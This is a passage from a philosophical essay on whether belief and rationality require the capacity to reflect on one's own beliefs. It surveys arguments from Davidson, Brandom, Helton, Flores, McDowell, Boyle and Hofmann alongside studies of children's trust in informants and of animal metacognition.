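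Roskies answers by citing experiments on infants. Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the babies looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies concludes that creatures without language can be surprised when the world fails to match their representation of it.

However, a baby could look longer without making that comparison. It might expect two toys, see one, and keep looking because its expectation had failed. It would then have thought about toys but not about its own expectation. Davidson could reasonably deny that this is surprise in his sense, but he would then have to show that every believer is capable of such surprise. The example of the man with the empty pocket doesn't show this. The man could find no coin, come to believe that it had fallen out,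 and start searching the floor without considering what he used to believe. A failed expectation and a changed belief would explain everything he did.

Tyler Burge rejects the general idea behind (2) as another case of hyper-intellectualisation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an individual can represent an objective world without representing the conditions that make this possible. A belief is true or false depending on how things are, and on Burge's view the believer doesn't need a thought about truth to have one, just as a speaker doesn't need a theory of grammar to produce a grammatical sentence.

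### Giving and asking for reasons

Robert Brandom holds that having beliefs depends on taking part in a social practice. Nelson (2024) explains in *The Nonlinguistic Mind* that, for Brandom, anyone who applies a concept does something that others can judge appropriate or inappropriate, and she must be able to give reasons for applying it if they ask. Followers of Wilfrid Sellars call the domain in which people ask for and give reasons "the space of reasons". In Brandom's version, people enter it by making assertions. An assertion is a commitment, because it entitles others to draw further conclusions and makes the speaker answerable for what she has said.

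Concepts also depend on inferences. Someone who has the concept of red can infer that something red all over is not green. Nelson describes a child who can reliably tell rabbits from everything else but refuses to call them animals. Her refusal is a good reason to doubt that she has the concept of a rabbit. A mouse might sort blue objects from green ones just as reliably, but nobody will ask it to justify its sorting. Brandom has compared animals' responses to their surroundings with iron rusting in damp air.

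If Brandom is right, having beliefs requires much of critical reasoning, since people who defend their claims have to treat some things as reasons for them. Young children are a difficult case for this view. In the hiding task described earlier, children under five usually failed to justify even their correct claims to know something, yet it would be strange to say that they had no beliefs about where anything was. The comparison with rust is also unfair to many animals, which, unlike iron, do something less when it stops being useful. A rat, for example, presses a lever less when pressing no longer brings food.

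Nelson accepts much of Brandom's picture but denies that it fits only speakers. Chimpanzees signal submission to higher-ranking chimpanzees with calls known as pant grunts. In Nelson's view, a pant grunt commits the caller to a place in the hierarchy, and other chimpanzees can draw conclusions from it and hold the caller to it. The grunt does resemble a commitment, but it is weaker evidence that chimpanzees give reasons, because no chimpanzee can ask another why it grunted. Nelson also argues that if concepts required language, nobody could ever acquire a concept. At the least, Brandom must explain how children with no concepts learn to join a practice that requires them.

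José Luis Bermúdez makes a narrower claim in *Thinking without Words* (2003). He accepts that animals and infants think about the world, but argues that thinking about thoughts requires language. To examine a thought, one has to hold it in mind and consider how it is put together, and he thinks only a sentence makes this possible. He concludes that logical concepts such as "not" also require language, because in his view using them involves considering how the parts of a thought contribute to its truth or falsity.

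Nelson objects that this relies on a formal view of inference that does not fit how ordinary adults reason, and the results with Wason's cards support him. But the objection damages what Bermúdez says about logic more than what he says about thoughts. An ape might work out which cup has the food without attending to logical form, and still be unable to wonder whether it was right. If Bermúdez is correct about thinking about thoughts, language may be necessary for a full concept of belief, as (3) says. But (2) is then false, because infants and animals have beliefs they cannot question.

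### Burge on propositional thought in animals

Burge attributes more to animals than Bermúdez does. In "Steps toward Origins of Propositional Thought" (2010), he argues that some animals' thoughts have the structure of propositions. Aguilera sets out Burge's argument and then criticises it in "Why the Content of Animal Thought cannot be Propositional" (2018).

Burge begins by contrasting thought with perception. Someone who sees a body on a hill picks out a particular thing and represents it as a body. In perception, he holds, general elements like "body" always characterise some particular thing that the perceiver seems to see. But someone who thinks "that smudge on the hill is not a body" uses the concept of a body without applying it to the smudge or to anything else. Burge calls this pure predication and takes it to be what makes a thought propositional. "If" and "or" have a similar effect,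 since someone can think that a shape is either a body or a shadow without deciding that it is a body.

Burge concludes that animals that reason with "not", "or" and "if" must have propositional thoughts. He thinks apes reason this way in Josep Call's experiments with hidden food, which he interprets as cases of disjunctive syllogism. He adds that animals reason like this about different subjects, which he regards as the hallmark of logic.

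Aguilera accepts that the apes make inferences but denies that this shows pure predication. Their inference, "A or B; not A; so B", is valid whatever the internal structure of A and B, whereas pure predication concerns that structure. She thinks pure predication requires understanding what it would be for anything at all to be a body, as people do when they think that every planet is a body. Choosing between two containers does not require this. Like Hurley, she doubts that animals reason so generally, and she finds no evidence that monkeys can extend their inferences about dominance beyond social life.

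Burge could reply that Aguilera sets a higher standard than he does. On Burge's account, an ape that thinks "the food is not in this container" has already used a concept without applying it. But the ape may not think this. It may only be guessing again, as Carey suggests, or using a mental map like the one Rescorla attributed to Chrysippus's dog. The experiments therefore give Burge's conclusion only modest support.

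This would matter less if beliefs did not need Burge's kind of structure. Aguilera notes that many philosophers use "proposition" more loosely, so that any representation of a fact, including a mental map, has propositional content. An ape with a mental map of the containers could then believe the food was in the second one, and change its mind if that one turned out to be empty too.

### Helton on beliefs that nobody can revise

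Some philosophers think that the ability to change one's mind is essential to belief. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues as follows:

(1) If someone believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence that it is false, she has a rational obligation to revise the belief.

(2) If someone has a rational obligation to revise a mental state, she can revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.

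If someone has strong, undefeated evidence that one of her beliefs is false, she can revise it with the mechanisms and skills she already has.

Revising a belief here means giving it up, suspending it or holding it less strongly. Other obligations can outweigh the one in (1). For example, a mother who sees security footage of her child shoplifting rationally ought to stop believing that the child is innocent, even if morality requires her to trust the child's word.

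Critics of (1) say that people cannot have obligations about their beliefs because they cannot choose what to believe. Helton replies that a person who hurts a friend ought to feel remorse, even though nobody can feel remorse at will. If the friend discovered that the remorse was fake, they would have a further reason to be hurt. Emotions and beliefs are open to criticism because they reflect what a person cares about. People also have many abilities they do not exercise by choice, such as falling asleep or recognising a voice, and Helton requires only an ability of this kind.

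Helton supports (2) with the example of someone who cannot read Mandarin. A Mandarin text might prove that one of this person's beliefs is false, but she isn't irrational for keeping the belief, even though she could take lessons. Helton doesn't think other mental states excuse people in this way. A juror may dislike a defendant so much that she attends only to the incriminating evidence and cannot change her mind while she feels that way. Helton thinks the juror ought to change her mind anyway, because her dislike, rather than the lack of a skill, is stopping her.

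The view has the strange consequence that someone can stop believing something just by losing the ability to revise that opinion. In one example, Sheryl has good evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one opinion, although her mind otherwise works normally. The market moves to Sundays. There are flyers about the move, her friends keep telling her about it, and she even comes across the market one Sunday. She still tells everyone it is on Fridays and turns up every Friday with her shopping bags. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes the market is on Fridays. Sheryl must instead be supposing it, pretending it, or merely entertaining the thought.

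Most people would probably say that Sheryl believes it, because she asserts it sincerely, acts on it and reasons from it. Helton denies that these are enough. Carolyn, a teenager in a novel, sincerely says that her uncle is a vampire, and the idea guides much of what she does and thinks. He turns out to have been abusing her. Helton thinks it more natural to see the vampire as a fantasy that helps Carolyn cope with what she really believes. But Carolyn's fantasy depends on a belief that it conflicts with, while Sheryl seems to have no other opinion about when the market is.

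Critics could also use Helton's response to a similar argument against her. The argument is that people ought to form their beliefs on good evidence, and therefore that they can. Some psychologists think that people automatically believe whatever they entertain. If that left people unable to form beliefs on good evidence, the argument would imply that they have hardly any beliefs. Helton says that in that case we should reject the supposed obligation. A critic could likewise say that Sheryl is an exception to the obligation to revise. Helton can answer that it is much easier to accept that one woman lacks one belief than that people have hardly any beliefs, but then her argument depends on how much weight we give to the intuition about Sheryl.

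### Flores on masked capacities

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, reaches a conclusion close to Helton's but rejects (1), because animals have beliefs and it makes little sense to say that they have obligations. Flores asks what people use the concept of belief for. Edward Craig had asked the same question about the concept of knowledge, and proposed that it serves to identify good informants. Flores suggests that one use of the concept of belief is to identify attitudes that people can change by offering evidence. If someone believes that a meeting is on Tuesday, for example, it makes sense to show him the calendar.

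To be useful in this way, the concept cannot apply only to attitudes that are easy to change, since many ordinary beliefs are stubborn. It also cannot apply to every attitude that evidence might dislodge by a freak accident. Flores concludes that a believer must have a capacity to respond to relevant evidence by rationally updating the belief. A capacity can be present but masked, as when packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. Distraction, social pressure or a wish to keep the belief can similarly stop someone from responding to evidence even though she has the capacity to do so.

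This capacity requires neither language nor reflection. Bees seem to update their mental maps when other bees dance to show where the pollen is. Caterpillars climb trees by following the light, and if someone puts a lamp at the bottom of the tree, they climb down and starve. Flores counts the bees, but not the caterpillars, as responsive to evidence. Flores allows the updating to be subpersonal, so the requirement is very easy to meet. A bee could meet it even if nothing at the personal level explained the change in its map, but the bee would then not have responded to a reason in the sense that matters to Melis and Monsó.

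If every failure to respond could be blamed on a mask, no attitude would be too rigid to be a belief. Flores tries to prevent this by asking what happens when nothing interferes. Someone marking essays in her flat may imagine that she is on a tropical holiday. She can see that she is not, and her beliefs reflect this, but the daydream continues, so it isn't a belief. Sheryl's opinion about the market would fail the same test. For real people with immovable opinions, we need independent evidence that they have a capacity to respond that is being masked.

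### Delusions

Psychiatric delusions are a hard test for any such view. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their spouse. People with Cotard delusion say that they are dead. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. If delusions are beliefs and cannot change, Helton and Flores are both wrong.

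One response is that delusions are not beliefs. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft suggested that patients imagine these things and mistake their imaginings for beliefs. But patients often defend their delusions, and some become upset with or aggressive towards someone they believe is an impostor. Patients also reason from their delusions. One man with Cotard delusion concluded during a visit to South Africa that he must be in hell, since it was hot and he was dead.

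Flores thinks that delusions are beliefs and that patients can respond to evidence against them. Many patients work hard to avoid such evidence, which would be pointless if they could not respond to it. This is suggestive at best, because people also avoid arguments that they merely find unpleasant. Cognitive behavioural therapy provides better evidence. When it succeeds, patients consider evidence against the delusion and abandon it, and the success rate is fairly high. Strange experiences, cognitive biases and the pain of admitting that something is badly wrong could explain why patients are prevented from using this capacity for so long. However, therapy cannot show that the patients it fails to help have the capacity too.

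Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, defend the opposite view, that there is no limit to how irrational a believer can be. They point out that strange experiences cannot fully explain Capgras delusion. Like people with Capgras delusion, patients with damage to one part of the frontal lobes lack the usual emotional response to familiar faces, but they do not conclude that their relatives are impostors. So the deluded patients' reasoning must also have gone wrong.

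Smithies, Lennon and Samuels argue mainly against David Lewis, who thought that anyone with beliefs must be at least minimally rational. Schwarz, in *On Smithies, Lennon, and Samuels on irrational belief*, gives an example of the wider family of views they oppose, the idea that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would help to satisfy one's desires if it were true. Smithies and colleagues do not think actual delusions refute Lewis, because delusions differ only in degree from superstition, prejudice and self-deception. A standard of rationality low enough to include ordinary irrational people will probably include deluded people too.

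They ask us to imagine people who are less and less rational, ending with communities of alien "madmen" whose convictions have none of the rational roles that beliefs usually have. They argue that any cutoff for belief in this series would be arbitrary. They think people understand belief partly through their own experience of it as a feeling of conviction, which the madmen could also have.

There can be a boundary between two states even if a series of small steps connects them. Childhood shades into adulthood, but toddlers are not adults. Flores also has a principled reason for drawing a line, because calling the aliens' convictions "beliefs" would suggest that it was worth offering the aliens evidence. Smithies and colleagues could answer that a conviction can be a belief even if arguing with its holder is useless. If they are right, having beliefs requires even less than Helton and Flores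 suppose, and certainly doesn't require the ability to question them.

### Revising without questioning

Even if Helton or Flores is right that every believer can respond to evidence, it would not follow that every believer can question her beliefs. Melis and Monsó imagine a thirsty gazelle that scans a waterhole, sees no predators and comes to believe that it is safe to drink. When it hears a rustle in the bushes, it comes to believe that it is not safe, and runs. All of these thoughts are about the waterhole and its surroundings. To question its belief, the gazelle would need a thought about the belief or the evidence for it, but it can change its mind without such a thought.

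Helton's wording leaves room for such a believer. She requires believers to be able to respond to overriding defeaters, meaning evidence that a belief is false. That evidence must be undefeated, but the believer does not have to check that it is. Whether responding to undermining defeaters requires the concept of belief is a separate question. The Mandarin example even suggests that a toddler who cannot understand that a witness is unreliable has no obligation to revise her belief on that account.

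*Rationality and Higher-order Awareness* argues that rationally changing one's opinions depends on being able to keep something like a running record of one's own mental states. This would make revising beliefs more like questioning them. The claim is plausible for a detective who hears a piece of testimony and has to remember whether she has already taken it into account, but less so for the gazelle, which needs to notice the rustle and gains nothing by recalling that it used to think the waterhole was safe.

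Davidson would reply that the gazelle has no beliefs, so it has none to revise. This is consistent, but it assumes that believers must have the concept of belief. He could not then defend that assumption by pointing out that believers must respond to evidence.

A person might also be able to question an opinion without being able to revise it. Sheryl's lesion affects only her ability to give up her view about the market. She could presumably still read the flyers, recognise that they are excellent evidence, and admit that she ought to change her mind, but then set off for the market on Friday anyway.

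## Does the ability to reflect transform a mind or build on what it already does?

The man who finds no tomatoes in his pantry thinks no more about his evidence than the gazelle does when it hears a rustle in the bushes. But he could explain why he changed his mind if someone asked, and he could wonder whether he had looked carefully enough. Many reflectivists hold that this ability makes his change of mind different in kind from the gazelle's, even if nobody asks.

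This version of reflectivism avoids the regress arguments, but its defenders still have to explain how an ability can affect what someone does when they aren't using it.

### Stepping back from an inclination

John McDowell distinguishes responding to reasons from responding to reasons "as such". He accepts that an animal running from a predator is responding to a reason, namely the danger. But a person who feels an urge to run can also step back and ask whether the danger is a sufficient reason to run here and now. A firefighter at a burning house may feel the urge and decide that the danger is not a sufficient reason to run. McDowell reserves the term "rational animals" for creatures that can step back in this way.

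Someone who jumps out of the way of a falling tree has no time to reflect on her reasons. McDowell would say that she still responds to the danger as a reason, because she has the capacity to ask whether it is a reason to jump. Hofmann (2024), in *Rationality and Reflection*, calls this McDowell's "modal move" because it replaces actual reflection with the possibility of reflection.

McDowell also thinks that the ability to reflect affects how people perceive. As Melis and Blakey report, he argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that perception has conceptual content in creatures that can reflect, but not in others. When an adult sees that a gate is shut, what she sees is already something she could assert, doubt or give as a reason for climbing over. A dog may stop at the same gate, but on McDowell's view it does not perceive the gate in a form it could question.

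Christine Korsgaard describes a problem that only reflective creatures have. An animal's perceptions incline it to believe things and its desires incline it to act, and it follows these inclinations. A human being can notice an inclination and step back from it, and then has to decide whether to follow it. "The reflective mind cannot settle for perception and desire," Korsgaard wrote in 1996, because it needs a reason.

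Suppose a woman notices that she believes a rumour about her neighbour mainly because she dislikes him. Until then the belief had simply come to her. If she goes on believing the rumour, she now does so despite having a doubt about it. Korsgaard's description fits this woman better than the man with the tomatoes, since he never notices an inclination or has to decide about one. To include him, Korsgaard also has to say that reflection matters even when people could reflect but don't.

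### Additive and transformative theories

In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Boyle (2012) distinguishes two views of how reflection relates to the rest of the mind. Additive theories explain perceiving and wanting without mentioning reflection, then add reflection as a separate power that monitors and regulates what the creature believes and does. On these theories, an adult human has the same sort of perceptions and desires as other animals, plus the ability to check them. On a transformative theory, which Boyle prefers, the power to reflect changes what perceiving and wanting are, so an adult human's perceptions and desires differ in kind from those of other animals.

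*Transformative embodied cognition* compares the additive picture to a building in which reason is a separate storey. It finds this picture in recent work on how thinking depends on bodily skill, and argues that a transformative view would suit that work better.

Boyle argues that additive theories face two difficulties, both similar to classic difficulties for René Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. Critics asked Descartes how an immaterial mind could move a body. Boyle's Interaction Problem is how perceptions and desires that are independent of reason could interact with it in the right way. Suppose a woman sees smoke and judges that something is on fire. If seeing the smoke is only an outside event that her reason has to deal with, it may cause her judgement without showing her why the judgement is correct.

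A similar problem arises when people use reason to change a belief. Gertler's second juror could stop believing the defendant was guilty only by imagining him asleep. He was managing his belief from outside, which most people don't have to do when they see that a belief is badly supported. An additive theorist needs to explain why they don't.

The other difficulty Boyle raises is the Unity Problem. Someone who sees smoke thinks "I see smoke", not "the animal I am in charge of sees smoke". If reflection is a separate power that oversees an animal's perceptions and desires, it is unclear what entitles the person reflecting to call that animal "I" rather than "it". Burge's argument about the first-person concept rests on a related point.

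An additive theorist has a fairly good answer to the Unity Problem. The inspector is only a metaphor, and separate powers can belong to the same person. The woman who sees the smoke can also wonder whether it is really steam, just as a singer can hear that she is flat.

The Interaction Problem is harder to answer, but its first half should persuade only people who already doubt that a perception could support a belief without the help of reason. On the competence accounts of Lord, Sylvan and others, when the toddler sees the empty box, its being empty is her reason for no longer believing that the toy is there, even though she cannot evaluate reasons. If perception can support a toddler's beliefs in this way, it can presumably support an adult's in the same way. A reflectivist will deny that it supports the toddler's, but the Interaction Problem gives no independent reason to deny this.

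Transformative theories also face difficulties. *Transformative Theories of Rationality* argues that if other animals don't perceive in precisely the sense in which people do, then they don't perceive at all. That conclusion is hard to accept, since a hawk diving at a mouse can surely see it. The paper also argues that transformative theorists confuse two things perception gives people, knowledge of their surroundings and something to reflect on. A creature could have the first without the second.

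Boyle could reply that walking on two legs and walking on four are both literally walking, even though they are different kinds. Likewise, people and hawks might both see, in different ways. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the transformative view's challenge to the claim that the toddler responds to reasons. If a hawk really sees, though in a different way from people, then the toddler might really respond to reasons when she responds to her evidence, though in a different way from someone who can reflect.

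Boyle's view seems to have changed. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, finds a "striking 'additive' element" in his recent work. Boyle now thinks that all human thinking involves a basic self-awareness that does not require thinking about oneself. A woman absorbed in counting her change might have it, since she could say at once what she was doing if someone interrupted her. Boyle treats the capacity to reflect as a further accomplishment, and Roessler asks whether he can consistently do so and remain a reflectivist. If reflection comes later, something other than the ability to reflect makes human minds distinctive, and a toddler might already have it.

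### Hofmann's two levels

Hofmann accepts that reflection is valuable but denies that all rationality requires it. On his two-level view, people often respond to reasons without reflection, and sometimes they also respond reflectively. Suppose a woman sees lights on next door and concludes that her neighbour is at home. To respond to this reason, she must be aware that the lights are on and competent to form the belief that this fact supports. She doesn't have to know that the fact is a reason. If she does, she can also justifiably conclude that her belief about her neighbour is justified. Hofmann thinks this gives her a second piece of knowledge but doesn't improve the first.

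Hofmann also questions McDowell's modal move, since some things depend on unused capacities and others do not. A bridge's safety depends on how much weight it could carry, even if no heavy lorry ever crosses it, while winning a football match depends on the goals actually scored. He finds no explanation in McDowell's work of why being rational should be like being safe rather than like winning.

A reflectivist might answer that rationality is like safety because we want to know whether people's beliefs would survive pressure. A person who can reconsider her reasons is better protected against error than one who can't. But this protection comes in degrees, and the toddler has some of it. She gave up her belief when the toy wasn't in the box, and she would have kept it if the toy had been there.

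Hofmann's main objection is that adults often lack the capacity that McDowell requires. Suppose a woman sees a grey object and believes that it is grey. For McDowell, her reason is the perceptual state itself, which supports her belief only if she is really seeing the object's colour. But she would have formed the same belief if the object had been blue and an illusion had made it look grey. She has no access to the visual processing that makes the difference between the two cases. Hofmann argues that she can tell by introspection that the object looks grey, but not that she is really seeing its colour, so she can't recognise her reason as a reason.

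She might ask someone else, but then perception would no longer give her knowledge on its own. She might know that the lighting is good, but she would have to learn this by perception too, and the same question would arise. Hofmann also considers the view that her reason is the fact that the object is grey, not her perception of it. To recognise this fact as a reason, she would already have to know that the object is grey, so the fact couldn't be her reason for coming to believe it. Hofmann concludes that McDowell's requirement would deprive adults of ordinary perceptual knowledge.

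McDowell has a reply to the main part of this argument. He thinks that when perception goes well, it puts a person in a position to know that she knows something by perceiving it. Someone under an illusion can't tell that she is, but it doesn't follow that someone seeing properly can't tell that she is seeing properly. Similarly, people who are awake normally know that they are awake, even though dreamers often can't tell that they are dreaming. Hofmann's argument is therefore not decisive, although it shows that McDowell's account of rationality depends on a disputed theory of perception.

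### Does responding to reasons require grasping undermining defeaters?

In another paper, Hofmann constructs an argument for reflectivism in order to reject it. The argument concerns undermining defeaters, such as the traffic warden's warning that the passer-by who gave directions was a liar. With a premise that does no work left out, it runs as follows:

(1) Anyone who can respond to reasons can give up a belief because of an undermining defeater.

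(2) Anyone who can give up a belief because of an undermining defeater has the concept of belief.

So anyone who can respond to reasons has the concept of belief.

Premise (2) is plausible because an undermining defeater concerns the support for a belief. To understand the warning, the visitor seems to need to think that the directions were a poor reason for believing something. The conclusion, which Davidson reached through an argument about surprise, would exclude any toddler who cannot yet think about beliefs.

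Hofmann rejects (1) in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*. He argues that to act rationally, a creature needs beliefs formed for good reasons. A creature that could only weed out badly supported beliefs would have nothing to act on. But one that forms beliefs for good reasons can act on them even if it never responds to an undermining defeater. Hofmann concludes that the ability to form beliefs for good reasons is essential to rationality, and that there is no similar argument for the ability to respond to undermining defeaters.

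Hofmann gives two examples to show that a creature that responds to reasons without being able to evaluate them would still lose some of its beliefs. Shahid hears the doorbell and believes that someone is at the door. He opens it, sees nobody, and gives up his belief because what he sees is an overriding defeater. Liz also hears a bell, but she is on the phone and doesn't go to look. She believes that someone is at the door now, and the ringing supports only a belief about that short period. When the period has passed, her belief lapses. Hofmann regards this as part of responding properly to the bell, so she needs no further reason to give up the belief. He thinks that small children mostly have beliefs like this one, such as that Mummy is here now.

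Liz's case is more controversial, as Hofmann acknowledges. She might reasonably believe for some time that the caller is still waiting. The toddler's belief about the red box also differs from Liz's, because a toy usually stays where someone has put it. But the toddler can get rid of her belief as Shahid does, by looking.

The argument from action shows that forming beliefs for reasons is more basic than responding to undermining defeaters, but not that the more basic ability is sufficient for rationality. A visitor who couldn't respond to the traffic warden's warning would keep walking the wrong way, so the ability she lacks matters to action too. Hofmann agrees that it is best to have both abilities, but he says a reflectivist needs an argument for making the second a requirement. It would beg the question to assume that a creature is either completely rational or not rational at all. People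 often respond well to some kinds of reasons and badly to others, and we don't conclude that they respond to none.

Hofmann also suspects that (2) is false, strictly speaking. A creature might be disposed to stop relying on a thermometer whenever a red light came on, without having any thought about belief. But he thinks that an ordinary child could hardly acquire this disposition without the concept of belief. Suppose a child has learned to rely on a thermometer that shows whether something is too hot to touch, and a parent tells her to ignore it when the red light is on. The parent means that the child should form no belief from the reading. The child may instead mistake the red light, which is an undermining defeater, for an overriding one, and conclude that the thermometer shows the opposite of the truth, so that if it shows "too hot", the thing is safe to touch.

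Hofmann expects children to acquire the concept of belief before they learn about undermining defeaters. Melis and Blakey also reject reflectivism, but they think children may begin to respond to undermining defeaters before they can think about beliefs.

### From broken promises to an unreliable source

Children start out unable to reflect, so any theory of reflection has to allow for them gaining the ability. Melis and Blakey reason that if children must be able to think about thoughts before they can respond to undermining defeaters, there may be a real break between unreflective and reflective minds. If children can respond to these defeaters earlier, they argue, there is a stage in between.

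In the example of the traffic warden, the visitor learns from another person that her source is unreliable. Melis and Blakey are more interested in how someone could discover this for herself. They begin with an adult who has just started work in an office and has a colleague called Sam:

(1) Sam says he will be at a meeting, and she believes him. She goes and he isn't there, so she now believes he is not at the meeting.

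(2) The same thing happens when he says that he will come to lunch, and again when he promises to send her a document.

(3) She notices that Sam was the source each time, and generalises that he is unreliable.

(4) The next time Sam says that he will be somewhere, she suspends judgement.

In the first two steps, she responds to overriding defeaters, as the toddler does when she finds the box empty. The third step is a generalisation, like the one about barking dogs. Melis and Blakey hold that neither requires any thought about evidence. But in the fourth step she identifies what Sam says as apparent evidence and judges that it is probably misleading. Reflectivists say that identifying and assessing evidence in this way distinguishes a rational mind.

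If a young child can take the same steps, she can start to evaluate evidence using abilities she already has. Melis and Blakey describe the process as recursive, meaning it applies a procedure to its own results. The child first responds to evidence by forming beliefs about where people and things are. She then treats several of those beliefs together as evidence and forms a belief about the source that misled her.

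This description omits the child's memory of what Sam said. She can't learn anything about his reliability from believing that he isn't at the meeting unless she also remembers that he said he would be there. So she has to keep track of what people say and compare it with how things turn out, which demands more of her memory and understanding. But she still only needs to think about what Sam said, not about what she or anyone else believed, so the argument probably still holds.

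A reflectivist might object that evidence is always evidence for believing something, so the child would need the concept of belief to think that a source of evidence is unreliable. Melis and Blakey accept this for anyone who fully understands the thought, but they argue that a child can use a concept before she fully grasps it. For example, a child may pick out glasses correctly and say that one is on the table, although she can't explain what glasses are for or how they differ from cups. She comes to understand this through practice and correction.

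Melis and Blakey think that children acquire the concept of evidence in a similar way. At first a child responds to evidence without having the concept. When she first judges a source to be unreliable, she understands that the pieces of information it gives her have something in common and deserve a negative evaluation, though she cannot yet say that they are supposed to support beliefs. Later she may notice that other people respond to their surroundings much as she does, and so can be sources of evidence too. When they disagree with her, she can learn that people represent the world differently. Melis and Blakey suggest that the concept of belief begins here, but they do not claim to have explained this later stage in detail.

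### What children can say and whom they trust

Children are slow to learn to give reasons. In the hiding task described earlier, most could not justify their claims to know something until about age five. The ability took longer to develop in the information-selection task that Blakey and colleagues gave to children aged three to eight in 2021. The share of children who gave a relevant explanation rose from about half at five to about 60% at six, between 75 and 80% at seven and over 90% at eight. Fewer gave a correct explanation, only about 30% at six and 50% at seven.

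Melis and Blakey describe a study by Butler and colleagues (2020) in which children aged three to seven chose between informants. Children of all ages chose a generally reliable informant over an unreliable one more often than expected by chance. Four- and five-year-olds also did better than chance at choosing someone who had checked the facts over someone who had not, but six- and seven-year-olds were better at explaining that choice. Many children of four or five therefore respond to differences in the quality of evidence before they can explain them well.

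Koenig and colleagues (2004) had three- and four-year-olds watch two adults name familiar objects. One adult always gave the right name, while the other made mistakes such as calling a shoe a ball. When asked whether anyone had said something wrong, children of both ages identified the inaccurate speaker more often than they would have by chance. The adults then gave different names, such as "mido" and "toma", for an object the children had never seen before. Children who had correctly judged both speakers accepted the reliable speaker's name in 67% of these trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked between the two names at random.

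Other researchers found similar results when they removed or postponed the question about who had been wrong, made the speakers less consistent, or waited several days before the second part of the test. Children's choices therefore do not seem to depend on an adult having just prompted them to think about mistakes.

Kidd and colleagues (2013) studied trust with the marshmallow task, in which a child can eat one marshmallow immediately or wait about 15 minutes and have two. Children usually give in after five or six minutes. Waiting makes sense only if the second marshmallow is likely to come, but psychologists often explain giving in by limited self-control. Before the task, an experimenter promised children aged three to five something attractive, such as new crayons or stickers, and two and a half minutes later she either brought it or didn't. The children then waited 12 minutes on average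 for the second marshmallow if she had kept her promise, and three if she hadn't. Michaelson and Munakata (2016) found something similar when the children had only watched the experimenter treat another adult well or badly.

### Why association remains possible

Melis and Blakey do not think that these experiments establish their view. The children in Koenig's study may just have associated one adult with wrong names, and so avoided the name that she offered. That would be unreflective learning, and it would not require any judgement about her as a source. To exclude this explanation, they say, the experiment would need a change of context, to see whether the children also discounted other kinds of evidence from the same person. (Researchers can use tests of this kind with animals too.)

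The marshmallow study did change the context, from crayons or stickers to sweets. But each child met only one experimenter, either reliable or unreliable. A child who had just been disappointed may have developed a bad feeling about the experimenter that made waiting for her less attractive. Researchers could distinguish this from a judgment that she was unreliable by seeing whether the child avoided her altogether or only doubted what she said. A child who has judged that Sam breaks his promises has no reason to refuse a biscuit he is already holding out to her, but a child who merely has a bad feeling about him might refuse it.

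Koenig's study also differs from the story about Sam because the children already knew what a shoe was, so they probably never believed the adult who called it a ball. They only had to notice that what she said conflicted with what they knew, whereas the office worker had to revise a series of beliefs that came from Sam. The marshmallow study is closer to the story in this respect, because the children had presumably expected to get the crayons.

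The choice between "mido" and "toma" also did not show whether the children treated the speaker's record as an undermining defeater. A child who had decided that this adult always got names wrong would have rejected "toma" as false, which is the mistake Hofmann expects from the child with the thermometer. A child who had decided that the adult's word was no evidence either way would also have preferred the other name. An experimenter could distinguish the two by having only the unreliable adult say which of two boxes holds a toy. The first child should search the other box, and the second should have no preference.

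### What a reflectivist can still say

Suppose better experiments rule out association and show that three-year-olds do judge some sources to be unreliable. A reflectivist could reply that these children already have some grasp of the concept of belief. This would mean reflection begins earlier than most people think, but not that it grows out of something simpler. The reply is easier to make about four-year-olds, many of whom pass the standard false-belief test, than about three-year-olds, who mostly fail it. It would be useful to know whether the children who pass are also the ones who distrust unreliable speakers.

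A reflectivist could also accept the whole story about Sam and say that it describes how a child becomes rational. On this view, the early stages are preparation, and the child's mind has changed in kind by the time she can say that she believes one thing because of another. Melis and Blakey reply that "transformation" is ambiguous. A girl who could barely do sums at seven may master integral calculus by 18. We could call that a transformation, but she already had a mathematical mind at seven. They argue that reflectivists must say that reflection depends on mechanisms that unreflective creatures lack, unless they treat the mind as a separate substance from the body. Reflectivism is false if reflection turns out to depend on responding to overriding defeaters and generalising, which toddlers can already do.

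The argument doesn't show this, because a new ability can arise from old ones and still change how a person does other things. Before a child learns to read, she sees printed words as marks on a page. She learns to read with abilities she already has, such as telling shapes apart and remembering sounds. Afterwards she can hardly look at a familiar word without reading it. A transformative theorist could say that reflection changes adult perception in much the same way, even when the adult isn't reflecting, and the story about Sam would not contradict this.

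Boyle's objections to additive theories do not easily apply to Melis and Blakey's account. He criticised theories in which reflection is an independent power that supervises perception and belief. In their account, the child who judges Sam unreliable does so by responding to evidence, as she was already doing. They therefore don't have to explain how two independent powers interact.

The example of reading also suggests that reflection could transform adult minds without being necessary for rationality. The child saw the marks before she could read them. In the same way, an adult may see an empty box as evidence in a way that a toddler can't, although seeing that the box is empty leads both to stop believing that the toy is there. McDowell accepts that an animal can respond to what is in fact a reason. If he is only reserving the word "rational" for creatures that can also question their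 reasons, Melis and Blakey can use another word for the toddler. If he means that her response is defective as a response to evidence, he needs to identify a defect other than her inability to question it.

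## Can animals evaluate their evidence?

A dog that no longer trusts someone can't explain why, as an office worker who no longer trusts Sam can, so researchers have to tell from its behaviour whether it has judged its evidence or only responded to it. Many animals notice when they don't know enough, which falls somewhere between the two. Melis and Monsó mention several examples. Hampton (2001) found that rhesus macaques decline memory tests when they cannot remember the relevant information. Foote and Crystal (2007) found that rats opt out of a test if it is too difficult given the information they have. Call (2010) found that great apes check again where food is before they choose, if a lot is at stake or checking takes little effort.

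Apes also seem to know when they are guessing. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered to exchange it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they had not seen the food go in. The same pattern held when they never saw the food go in and the researchers instead varied the number of places it might be.

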